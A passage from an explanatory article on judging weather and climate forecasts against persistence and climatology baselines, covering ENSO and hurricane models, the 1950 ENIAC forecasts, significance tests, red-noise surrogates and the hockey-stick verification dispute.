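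The attempt to limit ENSO-CLIPER to climatology and persistence probably did not fully succeed. The model can predict that warmth in one part of the Pacific will spread to another, which goes beyond climatology and persistence in the usual sense. Its predictors also include the pressure difference between Tahiti and Darwin, which forecasters would have had no reason to use without decades of research linking it to sea temperature.

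Landsea and Knaff reply that the ENSO-CLIPER regression only reproduces the average course of past events and is simpler than many statistical models and all dynamical ones. But a simple method can still contain insight. They test the linear inverse model for skill against ENSO-CLIPER, which they treat as having none, although both are linear regressions on past observations and do not differ sharply in kind.

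In practice, whether a forecast counts as "no skill" depends more on how people use it than on what it contains. Forecasters relied directly on the original hurricane CLIPER until better models arrived, by the 1980s. ENSO-CLIPER began as a baseline, but in *A Consolidated CLIPER Model for Improved August–September ENSO Prediction Skill* (2004), Lloyd-Hughes, Saunders and Rockett treated it as one of the more successful El Niño models and improved it by combining 18 variants. In their tests on August–September temperatures, the standard version's skill score against climatology was about 90% at the shortest lead and 20% four months ahead.

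Landsea and Knaff's other reply is more persuasive because it holds even if ENSO-CLIPER does contain some insight. ENSO-CLIPER, a cheap regression, did as well as or better than every expensive model up to eight months ahead. A weather service needs to know that when deciding how to spend its budget, whatever it calls the regression.

Another objection is that a persistence forecast can be useful. Someone who predicts in September that a strong El Niño will last until January is probably right, and the forecast helps a fisherman in Peru whether it came from a supercomputer or from the latest reading. Scoring it as "no skill" seems to deny that it has any value.

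The objection is right about value, but it does not make persistence a bad baseline. The fisherman cares about the forecast's total accuracy, which can be measured by its error or its skill against climatology. The weather service needs to know how much the supercomputer adds to the latest reading when deciding whether to pay for it. Landsea and Knaff's separate tests for useful and skillful forecasts cover both needs. In 1997–98, several models were useful up to five months ahead, although none beat ENSO-CLIPER at that range.

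Some critics think hurricane forecasts need a much stronger baseline. They argue that CLIPER5 and Decay-SHIFOR are poor measures of how difficult a season was to forecast, and that a consensus of models would be better, particularly for judging human forecasters. A consensus averages several models' forecasts, sometimes weighting them by past performance. Forecasters can see these models' forecasts when making their own, so comparing them with CLIPER5 credits them with skill that comes from the models.

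Measured skill depends heavily on the baseline. For the 2025 Atlantic forecasts that all the models made, the official track forecasts had a skill of 74% at 48 hours against CLIPER5, but 6% against HCCA, a weighted consensus that the National Hurricane Center uses. At 120 hours, their skill was 61% against CLIPER5 and −4% against HCCA.

The Center replies that the simple baselines do track forecast difficulty, as Cangialosi and colleagues summarize. In an unpublished study of the 1990 to 2009 seasons, it compared the yearly average errors of CLIPER5 and the official forecasts. CLIPER5's errors explained 67% of the year-to-year variance in official track errors at 24 hours, 40% at 72 hours and 23% at 120 hours. Decay-SHIFOR's errors explained between 50% and 69% of the variance in official intensity errors across all lead times. The Center concludes that both baselines are suitable, "if imperfect",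 for judging difficulty over a season or longer, but probably less useful for a single storm.

These figures support the Center for intensity and for short-range tracks. At five days, however, CLIPER5's errors explain less than a quarter of the variation in track errors. DeMaria and colleagues found a similar spread for 2012–20. When they pooled the lead times, the correlations between baseline and official errors ranged from 0.22 to 0.72, so the baseline errors explained between 5% and 52% of the variance in official errors.

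The correlations are also only a partial answer to the criticism. Seasons with large baseline errors tend to have large official forecast errors, but a baseline with twice the error every year would have the same correlations. They are therefore not evidence that CLIPER5 is hard enough to beat.

The better argument for CLIPER5 is that it stays the same. The Center reviews which models go into its consensus before each season, and the models improve, so a forecaster who improved at the same rate would show no gain against the consensus. CLIPER5 needs only a storm's position, motion, wind and date, so the Center can also run it for storms from decades ago, before today's models existed. This makes it more suitable than the consensus for measuring progress over the years, though the consensus is the better baseline for measuring what forecasters add to the models.

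## Scoring a model against persistence

A fair comparison gives the model and the baseline the same task. This rule is easy to break without noticing, for example by starting the two forecasts from different data. The skill score then partly measures that difference.

### The procedure

1. Choose the cases and lead times before looking at any results, and use the same ones for the model and the baseline.
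2. Build the baseline only from observations that had arrived when the model's forecast went out.
3. Compare both forecasts with the same verifying data, meaning the observations or reanalysis that stand for what happened.
4. If either forecast is missing for a case, drop that case for both.
5. Average the errors at each lead time, and only then divide one average by the other.

In the second step, a forecast of tomorrow's average temperature issued at noon cannot use today's average, because half the day is still to come. The latest complete value is yesterday's, so persistence has to use an average from two days before the target day. Giving the baseline today's average would make the model look worse than it is. Any damping factor, like the climatology, must come from earlier data.

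Missing forecasts can distort a skill score when they fall on days that are unusually easy or hard to forecast. Suppose persistence has an error of 2 °C on nine calm days and 12 °C on a stormy one, for an average of 3 °C. A model that also has an error of 2 °C on the calm days, but crashes and produces no forecast on the stormy day, has an average error of 2 °C. Its skill score is 0.33 if the stormy day is included in the average for persistence and zero if it is left out.

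Measurement error can also bias the comparison in the model's favor. Persistence starts from one measurement and is scored against another, so its error includes both measurement errors. If these are independent with variance n, its MSE rises from 2σ²(1 − ρ) to 2σ²(1 − ρ) + 2n. If a model averages out the noise in its starting data, its MSE rises by only n. With σ² = 1, ρ = 0.99 and n = 0.01, the MSE of persistence doubles from 0.02 to 0.04. A model whose MSE would be 0.03 with perfect measurements then scores zero instead of −0.50. With noisy data, a short average of recent values may be a better baseline than the latest value alone.

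### Converting from one baseline to another

Many papers give skill against climatology only. A reader can convert the score to another baseline without rerunning the model. Let E(model), E(clim) and E(pers) be the errors of the model, climatology and persistence, and let S(clim) and S(pers) be the model's skill scores against the two baselines. By definition,

1 − S(clim) = E(model)/E(clim)

1 − S(pers) = E(model)/E(pers)

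Dividing the second line by the first removes the model's error and leaves

1 − S(pers) = [1 − S(clim)] × E(clim)/E(pers)

For stationary anomalies and squared errors, E(clim)/E(pers) is 1/[2(1 − ρ)], which depends only on ρ, the autocorrelation at the forecast's lead time. If ρ = 0.95, the ratio is 10. A model with a skill of 0.85 against climatology then has 1 − S(pers) = 0.15 × 10 = 1.5, so its skill against persistence is −0.5. To beat persistence, its skill against climatology would have to exceed 2ρ − 1, or 0.90.

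The next table takes σ² = 1, ρ = 0.8 and a model with an MSE of 0.30.

| Baseline | Baseline's MSE | Model's skill score |
|---|---|---|
| Random draw from the record | 2.00 | 0.85 |
| Climatology | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| Persistence | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Damped persistence | 0.36 | 0.17 |

The last score is the lowest and the most informative. For red noise, no forecast based only on the series' own past can have an error below 0.36, so a model with an error of 0.30 must be using other information about the coming shock.

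*The impact of using persistence as a reference on forecast skill* (Mittermaier, 2007) uses simplified hypothetical cases to compare a score based on random forecasts with one based on persistence. Mittermaier calls persistence the "sterner test" and thinks it is the right one for an expensive weather model, but warns that it can make the same forecasts look worse. If a weather service switched from the first row of the table to the third, its published skill would drop from 0.85 to 0.25 without any change in its forecasts.

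A low score can also reflect the limits of what is predictable. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics*, objects that a skill score measures progress towards a perfect forecast, which is usually impossible because the starting observations contain errors. In the red-noise example, a forecaster who has only the past of the series can score at most 1 − 0.36/0.40 = 0.10 against persistence.

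Some authors use the ratio of RMSEs instead, which gives smaller skill scores. A skill of 0.25 in squared error is 1 − √0.75 ≈ 0.13 in RMSE. The conversion between baselines works for either measure, as long as all the errors use the same measure and come from the same cases.

### Why a high correlation can mislead

A model's forecasts may correlate almost perfectly with what happened and still be worse than persistence. If the forecasts have the best possible scaling and a correlation r with the outcome, their MSE is σ²(1 − r²). Take r = 0.985 and a slowly changing series with ρ = 0.99. Then

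E(model) = 1 − 0.985² = 0.0298

E(pers) = 2(1 − 0.99) = 0.0200

S(pers) = 1 − 0.0298/0.0200 = −0.49

The correlation of 0.985 is high, but it is lower than the 0.99 correlation between yesterday's value and today's. Almost any forecast that stays close to the latest value will correlate strongly with a series that changes slowly.

A forecaster can get this correlation by copying the latest value and adding a random number with a standard deviation of 0.1σ. The copy alone has a correlation of 0.99 with the outcome, and the noise lowers it to 0.985. The noise also raises the MSE from 0.02 to 0.03, so the skill against persistence is −0.5. On a graph, the lines for these forecasts and the observations would nearly coincide.

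### Models that copy the last value

A trained model can learn to do little more than copy the latest value, even if nobody intends it. Training usually minimizes squared error, and when ρ = 0.99, copying the latest value cuts that error by 98%, from 1 to 0.02. If the other inputs contain nothing useful, the best the model can do is multiply the latest value by 0.99. This is a sound forecast, but it is the same one damped persistence gives.

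When a model mostly copies the latest value, its forecast line on a graph looks like the observed line shifted one step to the right, so every turn appears one step late. The shift is easy to miss when the graph covers several years. Plotting the predicted change from the latest value against the actual change makes the copying obvious, because the predicted changes stay close to zero whatever the actual changes are.

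Scoring the changes is the same as scoring against persistence. Write x for the latest value, f for the forecast and o for the outcome. The forecast error f − o equals (f − x) − (o − x), the predicted change minus the actual change, and the error of persistence is the actual change with its sign reversed. So

S(pers) = 1 − ⟨(predicted change − actual change)²⟩/⟨(actual change)²⟩

A score of 0.25 means that the model accounts for a quarter of the mean squared change.

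The correlation between predicted and actual changes is a useful check, but it can be high even when a model predicts only a return to the average. Damped persistence always predicts such a return, and its predicted changes have a correlation of √[(1 − ρ)/2] with the actual changes, which is 0.32 for ρ = 0.8 and 0.63 for ρ = 0.2. A model needs a higher correlation than this to show skill beyond predicting a return to the average.

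In *Transferable Dual-Stream Representations for Mesoscale-Preserving Sea Surface Temperature Downscaling*, Doshi, Aravindan and colleagues (2026) warn that a model of sea temperature can reach a low RMSE by reproducing yesterday's map, and they define skill relative to that map. Their model, EddyFlow, predicts only the change since yesterday and adds it to yesterday's satellite-based map, which has a resolution of about 1 km. If it predicted no change anywhere, its forecast would be exactly persistence.

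In the experiments, however, "persistence" means sea temperatures from ERA5, a global reanalysis with a grid about 25 times coarser, interpolated to the fine grid. The paper also lists the error of yesterday's fine map, so a reader can calculate the score against either baseline. The figures for the Bay of Fundy and the Gulf of Mexico are from the best of three runs, in which a model trained on the Gulf of St. Lawrence was adjusted using one day of local data.

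| | Gulf of St. Lawrence | Bay of Fundy | Gulf of Mexico |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMSE of ERA5's coarse map (°C) | 2.023 | 4.670 | 2.892 |
| RMSE of EddyFlow (°C) | 0.552 | 0.723 | 0.379 |
| RMSE of yesterday's fine map (°C) | 0.520 | 0.682 | 0.303 |
| Published skill, against ERA5 | 0.73 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Skill against yesterday's fine map | −0.06 | −0.06 | −0.25 |

In all three places, yesterday's map was more accurate than the forecast. The changes that EddyFlow added to it made it worse on average.

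Yesterday's map is the right baseline because it is one of the model's inputs, and the skill score should measure what the model adds to its inputs. Doshi and colleagues leave the map out of the score for the same reason, calling it an "oracle", but an oracle would need information from the future, and this map was available when the forecast began. ERA5 would be a fair baseline for a model that had only coarse data.

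EddyFlow may still be useful for other purposes. Its maps contain about the right amount of detail at scales of 5 to 50 km, and realistic detail in slightly the wrong place increases the squared error. But yesterday's map has realistic detail too, so this alone is no reason to prefer the model.

### One test period or many

The choice of test period can change the conclusion about a model as much as the choice of baseline. In *Rolling-Origin Validation Reverses Model Rankings in Multi-Step PM10 Forecasting*, García Crespi, Yubero Funes and Alfosea Simón (2026) forecast daily levels of PM10, airborne particles up to 10 micrometres across, in Elche, Spain. They used XGBoost, a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees, and SARIMA, a classical extension of autoregression that can also model a weekly cycle.

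XGBoost, trained once on data from 2017 to 2022 and tested on 2023, beat persistence at every lead time from one to seven days, with skill scores between 0.23 and 0.30. A second test imitated routine use. The training data initially covered 2017–2019, and each month was forecast and then added to the training data before the next forecast, for 47 usable months up to the end of 2023.

In this rolling test, XGBoost scored −0.19 at one day and about zero at two to four days. It clearly beat persistence only at five to seven days, with scores of 0.07 to 0.14. At one day it failed to beat persistence in 34 of the 47 months, so a few bad months do not explain the negative score. SARIMA scored 0.03 at one day and about 0.2 at six and seven days, and was better than XGBoost at every lead time.

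The "reversal" in the title needs qualification. García Crespi and colleagues never tested SARIMA on the single split, so only XGBoost's ranking against persistence changed. The two tests also cover different years, and the models had much less training data in the early months of the rolling test. In the published outline of the procedure, the models use data up to day t − 1, but persistence uses day t. If the program did the same, the comparison was unfair to both models, most of all at one day ahead, although SARIMA still had positive skill.

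The positive scores at longer lead times are also weaker evidence than they seem. Once the autocorrelation has fallen to zero, a constant forecast of the average scores 1 − 1/√2 = 0.29 in RMSE. A score of 0.2 at six days could therefore come from a model that does little more than return to the average. García Crespi and colleagues acknowledge that climatology may be the harder baseline to beat at that lead time, but did not test it.

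### The first computer forecasts

In March and April 1950 a team of meteorologists made the first weather forecasts on an electronic computer, the ENIAC. Jule Charney, Ragnar Fjørtoft and John von Neumann, who described the results, compared the forecast maps with the observed ones by eye. No one scored the forecasts against persistence until much later. In *The ENIAC Forecasts*, Lynch (2008) rebuilt the program, ran it on reanalysis data for the same four days in 1949 and calculated the errors.

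The forecasts were for the height of the 500 hPa pressure surface over North America and the neighbouring oceans, 24 hours ahead. The model was a single equation in which air keeps its total spin as it moves. The computer solved it on a grid of 19 × 16 points and needed about 24 hours for each forecast, so it finished each one only around the time the forecast was for.

| Starting date, 1949 | RMSE, forecast (m) | RMSE, persistence (m) | S1, forecast | S1, persistence |
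|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 January | 113 | 95 | 61 | 62 |
| 30 January | 99 | 115 | 46 | 63 |
| 31 January | 93 | 89 | 46 | 58 |
| 13 February | 82 | 81 | 39 | 50 |

Persistence had a lower RMSE than the forecast in three of the four cases, though the difference was small in two of them. The forecast had a lower (better) S1 score in all four, though the first case was almost a tie.

The S1 score measures errors in the differences between neighbouring grid points. Brecht and Bihlo (2023), in *M-ENIAC*, give the formula. With ΔF for the forecast difference between two neighbours and ΔO for the observed one,

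S1 = 100 × Σ |ΔF − ΔO| / Σ max(|ΔF|, |ΔO|)

If the height drops by 60 m between two points and the forecast drop is 40 m, the pair adds 20 to the top sum and 60 to the bottom one. Meteorologists care about these differences because they determine the wind, which at this level blows roughly along the height contours and is stronger where the contours are close together.

Adding 50 m to every height leaves S1 unchanged, because the differences between heights stay the same. This explains much of the disagreement between the two measures. The average height in the four forecasts was wrong by +56, +31, −35 and +39 m, while the average error of persistence was always within 20 m of zero. The mean squared error is the square of the average error plus the variance of the errors around it. With the average error removed, the forecast beat persistence in three of the four cases. The standard deviations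 of the remaining errors were 98, 94, 86 and 72 m for the forecasts and 95, 115, 87 and 81 m for persistence.

A forecaster in 1950 could not have made this correction, because the sign of the error varied from case to case. The calculation shows only that the forecasts predicted the pattern of highs and lows fairly well but put the whole map too high or too low. The computer's forecast would have been more useful than yesterday's map for estimating the wind, but usually less useful for the height itself.

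An informal test from the time is consistent with the S1 scores. Charney sent the results to Lewis Fry Richardson, who had attempted a numerical forecast by hand decades earlier. Richardson asked his wife, Dorothy, to judge from the maps whether each forecast was better than assuming no change. She thought the forecasts were slightly better on average and the one from 31 January was definitely better, although persistence has the lower RMSE for that day.

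S1 is still not the right measure in general. It is lenient towards forecasts with exaggerated gradients, because the larger of the two gradients goes into the denominator. Doubling every gradient gives a score of 50, and so does halving every gradient, although the absolute errors are twice as large in the first case. An author who tries several measures and reports the most favourable one can also make chance look like skill. Authors can guard against this by choosing the measure for its intended use before calculating any scores, and by publishing the others alongside it.

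Lynch also reran the forecasts with a slightly different form of the equation that keeps a term the 1950 team had dropped. The RMSEs fell to 107, 89, 88 and 72 m, so this version beat persistence in three of the four cases, though by only 1 m for 31 January.

Brecht and Bihlo solved the equation with a neural network trained to satisfy the equation and match the starting map, without using past weather data. Its RMSEs were 66, 85, 78 and 68 m, lower than those of persistence in every case. They compared the network with the original version of the 1950 model. Against Lynch's improved version, most of the gain comes from the first case. The network also solved the equation for the whole globe, whereas the 1950 model held the heights fixed at the edges of its map, so the improvement over that model may not be due to machine learning.

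### When the ratio goes wrong

A skill score divides by the baseline's error, which can be very small, so averaging daily scores can give calm days too much weight. Suppose that on a calm day persistence misses by 0.1 °C and the model by 0.5 °C, and that on a stormy day persistence misses by 8 °C and the model by 2 °C. The model's skill scores are −4 and +0.75, which average about −1.6, although its total error is 2.5 °C against 8.1 °C for persistence. Averaging the errors before computing the skill gives +0.69, because the half-degree error on the calm day no longer outweighs the model's much larger improvement in the storm.

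The ratio is biased even then. Wheatcroft considers two equally good forecasts with independent, normally distributed errors, scored on N cases. The true skill of one against the other is zero, but the average score is

1 − N/(N − 2) = −2/(N − 2)

The bias is −0.25 for 10 cases, −0.07 for 30 and −0.02 for 100. It arises because the baseline's error is sometimes too low by chance and sometimes too high, and dividing by a number that is too low has the larger effect. Which forecast seems worse on average depends only on which one is in the denominator.

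The difference between the two errors has no such bias, and it keeps its units. Wheatcroft argues that authors should generally prefer it, although he accepts that some ratios are easy to understand. If a model's mean absolute error is 3 °C and the baseline's is 4 °C, the skill is 0.25, which means that the model's forecasts are on average 25% closer to the outcome than the baseline's. A skill of 0.25 in squared error is harder to interpret. Publishing both errors with the skill score lets readers calculate the difference or ratio, or convert the score to another baseline.

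### Pooling places with different climates

Combining forecasts from several places can make them appear skillful when they have no skill. Hamill and Juras (2006), in *Measuring forecast skill*, imagine two islands where forecasting is impossible because daily temperature is a random draw from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The mean is +α on the first island and −α on the second. Each forecast is a set of 100 random draws from the same island's distribution, so it contains no information beyond climatology.

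The event to forecast is a temperature above zero. With α = 1, it happens on 84% of days on the warm island and 16% on the cold one, and the forecast probabilities are close to those figures, which gives a Brier score of about 0.135. If the scorer pools the islands, the climatological forecast is 50%, because the event happens on half of all days, and its Brier score is 0.25. The forecasts then have an apparent skill of 1 − 0.135/0.25 = 0.46, because they get credit for one island being warmer than the other. With α = 2, the apparent skill would be about 0.91.

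Pooling places with different rainfall frequencies can raise a score substantially. Hamill and Juras scored forecasts of more than 5 mm of rain in a day across the United States, using January and February data from 25 years. They used the equitable threat score, which is the threat score with the hits expected by chance subtracted from both the numerator and the denominator. Pooling the whole country gave 0.415. Scoring six groups of places with similar rainfall frequency separately and averaging the results gave about 0.28.

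Pooling also gives some places more weight than others. In a second example, forecasts for one island had no skill and those for the other had an equitable threat score of 0.53. The event was much more common on the second island, which supplied over 98% of the hits. The pooled score was 0.50, whereas the average of the two islands' scores was 0.27.

Persistence is less vulnerable to the first problem than climatology, because the latest value at each place reflects the local climate. If the islands' forecasts were single random draws, their squared error would be 2σ² on each island, the same as for persistence, and the pooled skill would correctly be zero. Unequal weighting remains a problem for any baseline, because in a global average of squared errors, places with variable weather count for much more than places with steady weather.

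As one remedy, Hamill and Juras suggest calculating the skill separately for each climate and averaging the results. With few cases per climate, the ratios become unstable again. A compromise is to give each place its own climatology, average the baseline's errors over all places and divide once at the end. This scores the two unpredictable islands correctly but does not weight the places equally. Another option is to define the event locally, for example as a temperature above each island's median, so that it is equally common everywhere.

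They also recommend running the climatological forecast through the scoring program as a simple check. If the score is not zero, the program or the pooling is at fault. The same check works for persistence.

### The lead time at which skill reaches zero

Forecast users often want to know how far ahead a model is worth using. Wesselkamp, Albrecht and colleagues (2025), in *The Ecological Forecast Limit Revisited*, define the relative forecast limit as the first lead time at which the model's skill against a baseline falls to zero. They note that the limit is meaningful only if the model and the baseline are verified against the same data.

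The lead time at which a model loses its skill depends on the baseline. At long lead times persistence has twice the MSE of climatology, so if a model's forecasts fade towards the average, its skill against persistence approaches 0.5 instead of zero, and it can appear to have skill indefinitely. Scoring against climatology or damped persistence gives a limit that reflects how far ahead the model has real information about the future.

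At very short lead times, by contrast, persistence is hard to beat. Its error starts near zero, while a model usually starts with some error because its initial map does not match the observations exactly. Suppose the model's MSE starts at 0.05σ² and grows slowly, and the autocorrelation at a lag of k hours is 0.99ᵏ. Persistence then has an MSE of about 0.02σ² after one hour, 0.04σ² after two and 0.06σ² after three, so the model has negative skill at first and overtakes persistence only around the third hour. An evaluation that stops at the first lead time without skill would reject this model at hour one.

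García Crespi and colleagues instead define the limit as the longest lead time with positive skill, up to their maximum of seven days. This gives XGBoost a limit of seven days in both tests, even though it did worse than persistence at one day in the rolling test. They recommend reading the limit together with the scores at every lead time. It is simpler to state the full range of lead times at which the model is better than persistence, roughly five to seven days in the rolling test.

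The limit is often very uncertain because skill tends to level off as it approaches zero. If skill is falling by 0.02 a day and each score has a standard error of 0.04, the limit is uncertain by about two days in either direction.

### Testing whether the difference is real

A model can beat persistence in a small sample by luck. The usual check is a paired test. For each case i, subtract the model's error from that of persistence to get a difference dᵢ. The errors may be squared or absolute, as long as they are of the same kind. With n cases, an average difference d̄ and a standard deviation s of the differences, calculate

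t = d̄/(s/√n)

The denominator is the standard error of the average. In a large sample, a value of t beyond ±1.96 would occur 5% of the time if the two forecasts were equally good. This assumes the differences are independent, but forecasts made on successive days often have related errors, so they count as fewer than n independent cases.

Pairing the model's errors with persistence's errors helps because the same weather is usually hard for both forecasts. A stormy week raises both errors, and subtracting one from the other removes most of the shared variation. Comparing the two averages as if they came from different weeks would leave all of that variation in the estimated uncertainty of the difference.

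In the four ENIAC cases, the RMSE of persistence minus that of the forecast was −18, 16, −4 and −1 m. The average is −1.75 m with a standard error of 7 m, so t = −0.25, which is no reason to prefer either forecast. For S1 the differences were 1, 17, 12 and 11, with an average of 10.25, a standard error of 3.4 and t = 3.1. With only four cases the significance threshold is 3.18 instead of 1.96, so even the S1 result falls just short of significance, although the computer forecast scored better in every case. Two of the forecasts also started on consecutive days, which weakens the evidence further.

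To plan a test, a researcher can turn the formula around. If the true average difference is d, the number of independent cases that gives an 80% chance of detecting it is about

n = 7.8 s²/d²

The 7.8 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 0.84 provides the 80% chance. Halving the difference quadruples the number of cases.

The model in the earlier example has an MSE of 0.30, compared with 0.40 for persistence. If all errors are normally distributed and the model's errors have a correlation of 0.8 with the baseline's, s² for the squared errors is about 0.19 and a paired test needs about 150 cases. An unpaired test would need about 390. Against damped persistence, a stronger baseline with an MSE of 0.36, a paired test needs about 350 cases because the difference to detect is smaller.

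Comparing two versions of a good model is harder still. A typical upgrade may reduce the error of a leading weather model's five-day forecasts by only 0.5%, and confirming this takes more than 400 forecasts.

The bias Wheatcroft described in skill scores is a reason to test the differences between the model's and the baseline's errors. A test on the skill score, which is a ratio, would favor the baseline too often.

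Running more tests makes a false alarm more likely. If a model is no better than persistence and is tested 12 times independently, for different regions, variables and lead times, the chance that at least one test reaches the 5% threshold is 1 − 0.95¹² = 46%. Raising the confidence level of each test from 95% to 99.6% lowers that chance to 5%, but more cases are then needed to detect a real improvement. Naming one main region, variable and lead time in advance avoids the need for these extra cases.

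## Could red noise have produced the score?

Red noise can serve as a null hypothesis as well as a rival forecast. To see how good a score can arise by luck, the researcher generates thousands of random red-noise series with no connection to the outcome, scores each the same way as the model's output, and counts how many do at least as well as the model.

A model can pass this test and still forecast less accurately than damped persistence. For example, if its one-step forecasts have a correlation of 0.7 with the outcome over a very long record, that correlation is not due to luck. But if the series has a one-step autocorrelation of 0.9, damped persistence is still more accurate.

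### Why unrelated series correlate

A red-noise series stays above or below its average for long stretches, so a record of 100 values may contain only about ten separate swings. With so few swings, two unrelated series often line up by chance, just as ten coin tosses give at least seven of the same side about a third of the time.

The spread of these accidental correlations depends on both autocorrelations. For two unrelated series of length N, the variance of the correlation is approximately

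(1/N)[1 + 2 Σ ρ₁(k)ρ₂(k)]

where the sum runs over all lags k from 1 upwards. For red noise, ρ₁(k)ρ₂(k) = (φ₁φ₂)ᵏ, and the sum gives a variance of (1/N)(1 + φ₁φ₂)/(1 − φ₁φ₂). Independent values would give 1/N. The effective sample size is the number of independent values that would produce the same spread:

N_eff = N(1 − φ₁φ₂)/(1 + φ₁φ₂)

With N = 100 and both lag-1 autocorrelation coefficients at 0.9, the effective sample size is 100 × 0.19/1.81, or about 10. This raises the 5% significance threshold for a correlation from about 0.2 to about 0.6. A researcher who kept the 0.2 threshold would declare roughly half of all such pairs of unrelated series significant.

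If either coefficient is zero, the effective sample size is N. Spurious correlation therefore requires persistence in both series, so white noise is a poor substitute for a persistent predictor.

The formula breaks down for random walks, where φ = 1 and it gives an effective sample size of zero. The correlation between two unrelated random walks has a standard deviation of about 0.5, however long the record is. In *A statistical analysis of multiple temperature proxies*, McShane and Wyner (2011) drew 1,000 pairs of random walks, each 149 steps long, and found that large correlations were common. Statisticians have known about the problem since at least 1926, when Udny Yule published a paper on it.

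### The surrogate test

A formula is of little help when a model has many inputs and the researcher has tuned it. Simulation still works, because the researcher can put artificial series, called surrogates, through the same treatment as the real ones:

1. Fit red noise to each input series, which gives its φ and the size of its shocks.
2. Generate thousands of artificial sets of inputs with those values, without using the outcome.
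3. Put each set through the whole procedure, including any selection of inputs, tuning and rescaling.
4. Score each result against the real outcome.
5. Find where the real score falls among the artificial ones.

If 120 of 9,999 surrogate sets score at least as well as the real inputs, the p-value is (120 + 1)/(9,999 + 1), or 1.2%.

Researchers most often go wrong at the third step. If they try 20 candidate predictors and report the best, they also need to generate the surrogates in sets of 20 and keep only the best from each set. For 100 values and coefficients of 0.9, this raises the threshold from about 0.6 to about 0.8.

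An underestimated φ also makes the test too lenient. For 100 values with a true φ of 0.9, the approximation for short records gives a typical estimate of 0.85. Surrogates built with that estimate would put the threshold for a single predictor near 0.5 instead of 0.6.

Surrogates with long memory raise the threshold for a significant score further, because their slow swings are larger. Lengthening the record also helps less. For red noise, doubling the record doubles the effective sample size. For two long-memory series with a Hurst exponent H above 0.75, the effective sample size grows only as N^(4−4H), where N is the record length. With H = 0.9, doubling the record increases it by about a third.

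The same test applies to peaks in a spectrum, which people often take as evidence of a cycle. Red noise with φ = 0.8 has nine times as much variance at its slowest frequencies as white noise of the same total variance, so a tall peak there may be only noise. The peak has to stand out from the red-noise background. In an unsmoothed spectrum, 5% of frequencies exceed three times that background by chance. A record of 149 years has 74 frequencies, so three or four will pass by chance. To keep the chance of any false peak at 5%, the threshold must be about seven times the background, unless the researcher named the frequency in advance.

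### Temperatures before thermometers

Reconstructions of past temperature are a particularly hard case. Reliable thermometer records cover only about the last 150 years. For earlier centuries, climate scientists use proxies, which are natural records influenced by temperature, such as tree rings, ice cores, corals and lake sediments. They fit a statistical relationship between proxies and temperature in a calibration period, check it against thermometers in a separate verification period, then apply it to the distant past.

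Both the proxies and the temperatures are autocorrelated. McShane and Wyner put the one-year autocorrelation (φ) of Northern Hemisphere land temperature at nearly 0.6, and a third of their proxies had a φ of at least 0.5. When a proxy with φ = 0.9 is correlated with that temperature series, the effective sample size of 149 years is about 45. There are also far more proxies than years, so a close fit is easy to find.

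The usual score is the reduction of error, or RE:

RE = 1 − Σ(y − x)²/Σ(y − ȳ)²

Here y is the measured temperature in each year of the verification period, x is the reconstructed temperature, and ȳ is the average temperature of the calibration period. RE is thus a skill score against the climatology of the calibration period. A related score, the coefficient of efficiency (CE), uses the average of the verification period instead.

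The disputed reconstruction is the "hockey stick" of Michael Mann, Raymond Bradley and Malcolm Hughes, who in 1998 estimated Northern Hemisphere temperatures back to 1400. It shows fairly stable temperatures, then a sharp rise in the twentieth century. They calibrated it on 1902–1980 and verified it on 1854–1901. For the 1400–1449 step, which has the fewest proxies, they reported an RE of 0.51. This was well above the 99% threshold of 0.0 that they got from red-noise surrogates with a φ of 0.2.

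### Five thresholds for one score

In *Hockey sticks, principal components, and spurious significance*, McIntyre and McKitrick (2005) argued that these surrogates were much less persistent than real tree rings. They took the 70 North American tree-ring series that reach back to 1400, measured the autocorrelation of each at every lag, and simulated 10,000 networks of 70 trendless series with the same persistence.

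McIntyre and McKitrick also copied an unusual step in the original method. Mann and colleagues had summarized the tree rings with principal components, which are weighted combinations of series chosen to capture as much of the variance as possible. They first subtracted each series' 1902–1980 average instead of its average over the full record. Any series whose twentieth-century level differed from its earlier level then seemed to have a large variance and received a large weight. With this step, over 99% of the first principal components made from pure noise had a hockey-stick shape by McIntyre and McKitrick's definition, compared with 15% without it.

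When they regressed temperature on these noise components, the 99% threshold for RE was 0.59, and the reported 0.51 was only at the 90th percentile. Their reproduction of the reconstruction scored 0.46, with a CE of −0.26 and a squared correlation of 0.02 in the verification period.

Those scores show how noise can reach a high RE. The two formulas differ only in their denominators, so an RE of 0.46 and a CE of −0.26 together imply that 57% of the RE denominator comes from 1854–1901 being colder on average than 1902–1980. A flat line at the correct lower level would have an RE of 0.57, although it would contain no information about individual years. A noise series with a hockey-stick shape can raise RE in a similar way, because its average is also lower in the earlier period. Half of these series point downwards, but the regression reverses their sign.

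Huybers (2005), in *Comment on "Hockey sticks, principal components, and spurious significance"*, confirmed the bias in the principal components but found that McIntyre and McKitrick had not rescaled each simulated series to match the variance of temperature in the calibration period. Their series had about a quarter of the right variance. When Huybers added the rescaling, the 99% threshold dropped back to 0.0.

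Rescaling can greatly lower a series' RE. A series with a quarter of the target's variance has half its amplitude, so rescaling doubles all the series' departures from the calibration average. If the series had 1854–1901 at the right level before rescaling, it now puts those years twice as far below the calibration average as they were. Ignoring the series' own yearly fluctuations, its RE falls from 0.57 to exactly zero.

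In *Reply to comment by Huybers*, McIntyre and McKitrick (2005) accepted a threshold of about zero for a single rescaled series. But the original method used 22 series for 1400–1449, so they combined each of 1,000 simulated tree-ring components with 21 series of white noise. They ran each network through the method with rescaling and obtained a threshold of 0.54.

Wahl and Ammann (2007), in *Robustness of the Mann, Bradley, Hughes reconstruction of Northern Hemisphere surface temperatures*, found another flaw in the surrogates. The simulated tree rings all had nearly the same variance, unlike the real ones, and this gave their principal components the wrong persistence. With that corrected and the rescaling included, the 98.5% threshold was an RE of 0.0, again for a single component.

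| Test | What replaced the proxies | Threshold for RE | Is 0.51 significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study | Red noise with φ = 0.2 | 0.0 (99%) | Yes |
| McIntyre and McKitrick | One component of persistent noise | 0.59 (99%) | No |
| Huybers | The same, rescaled | 0.0 (99%) | Yes |
| McIntyre and McKitrick, reply | The same component with 21 white-noise series, rescaled | 0.54 (99%) | No |
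| Wahl and Ammann | One component with corrected variances, rescaled | 0.0 (98.5%) | Yes |

The reconstruction's score was the same throughout, and only the null changed. The rule that surrogates must go through the whole procedure supports both Huybers on rescaling and McIntyre and McKitrick on using a full network. However, 21 white-noise series are a doubtful substitute for real proxies, many of which are persistent.

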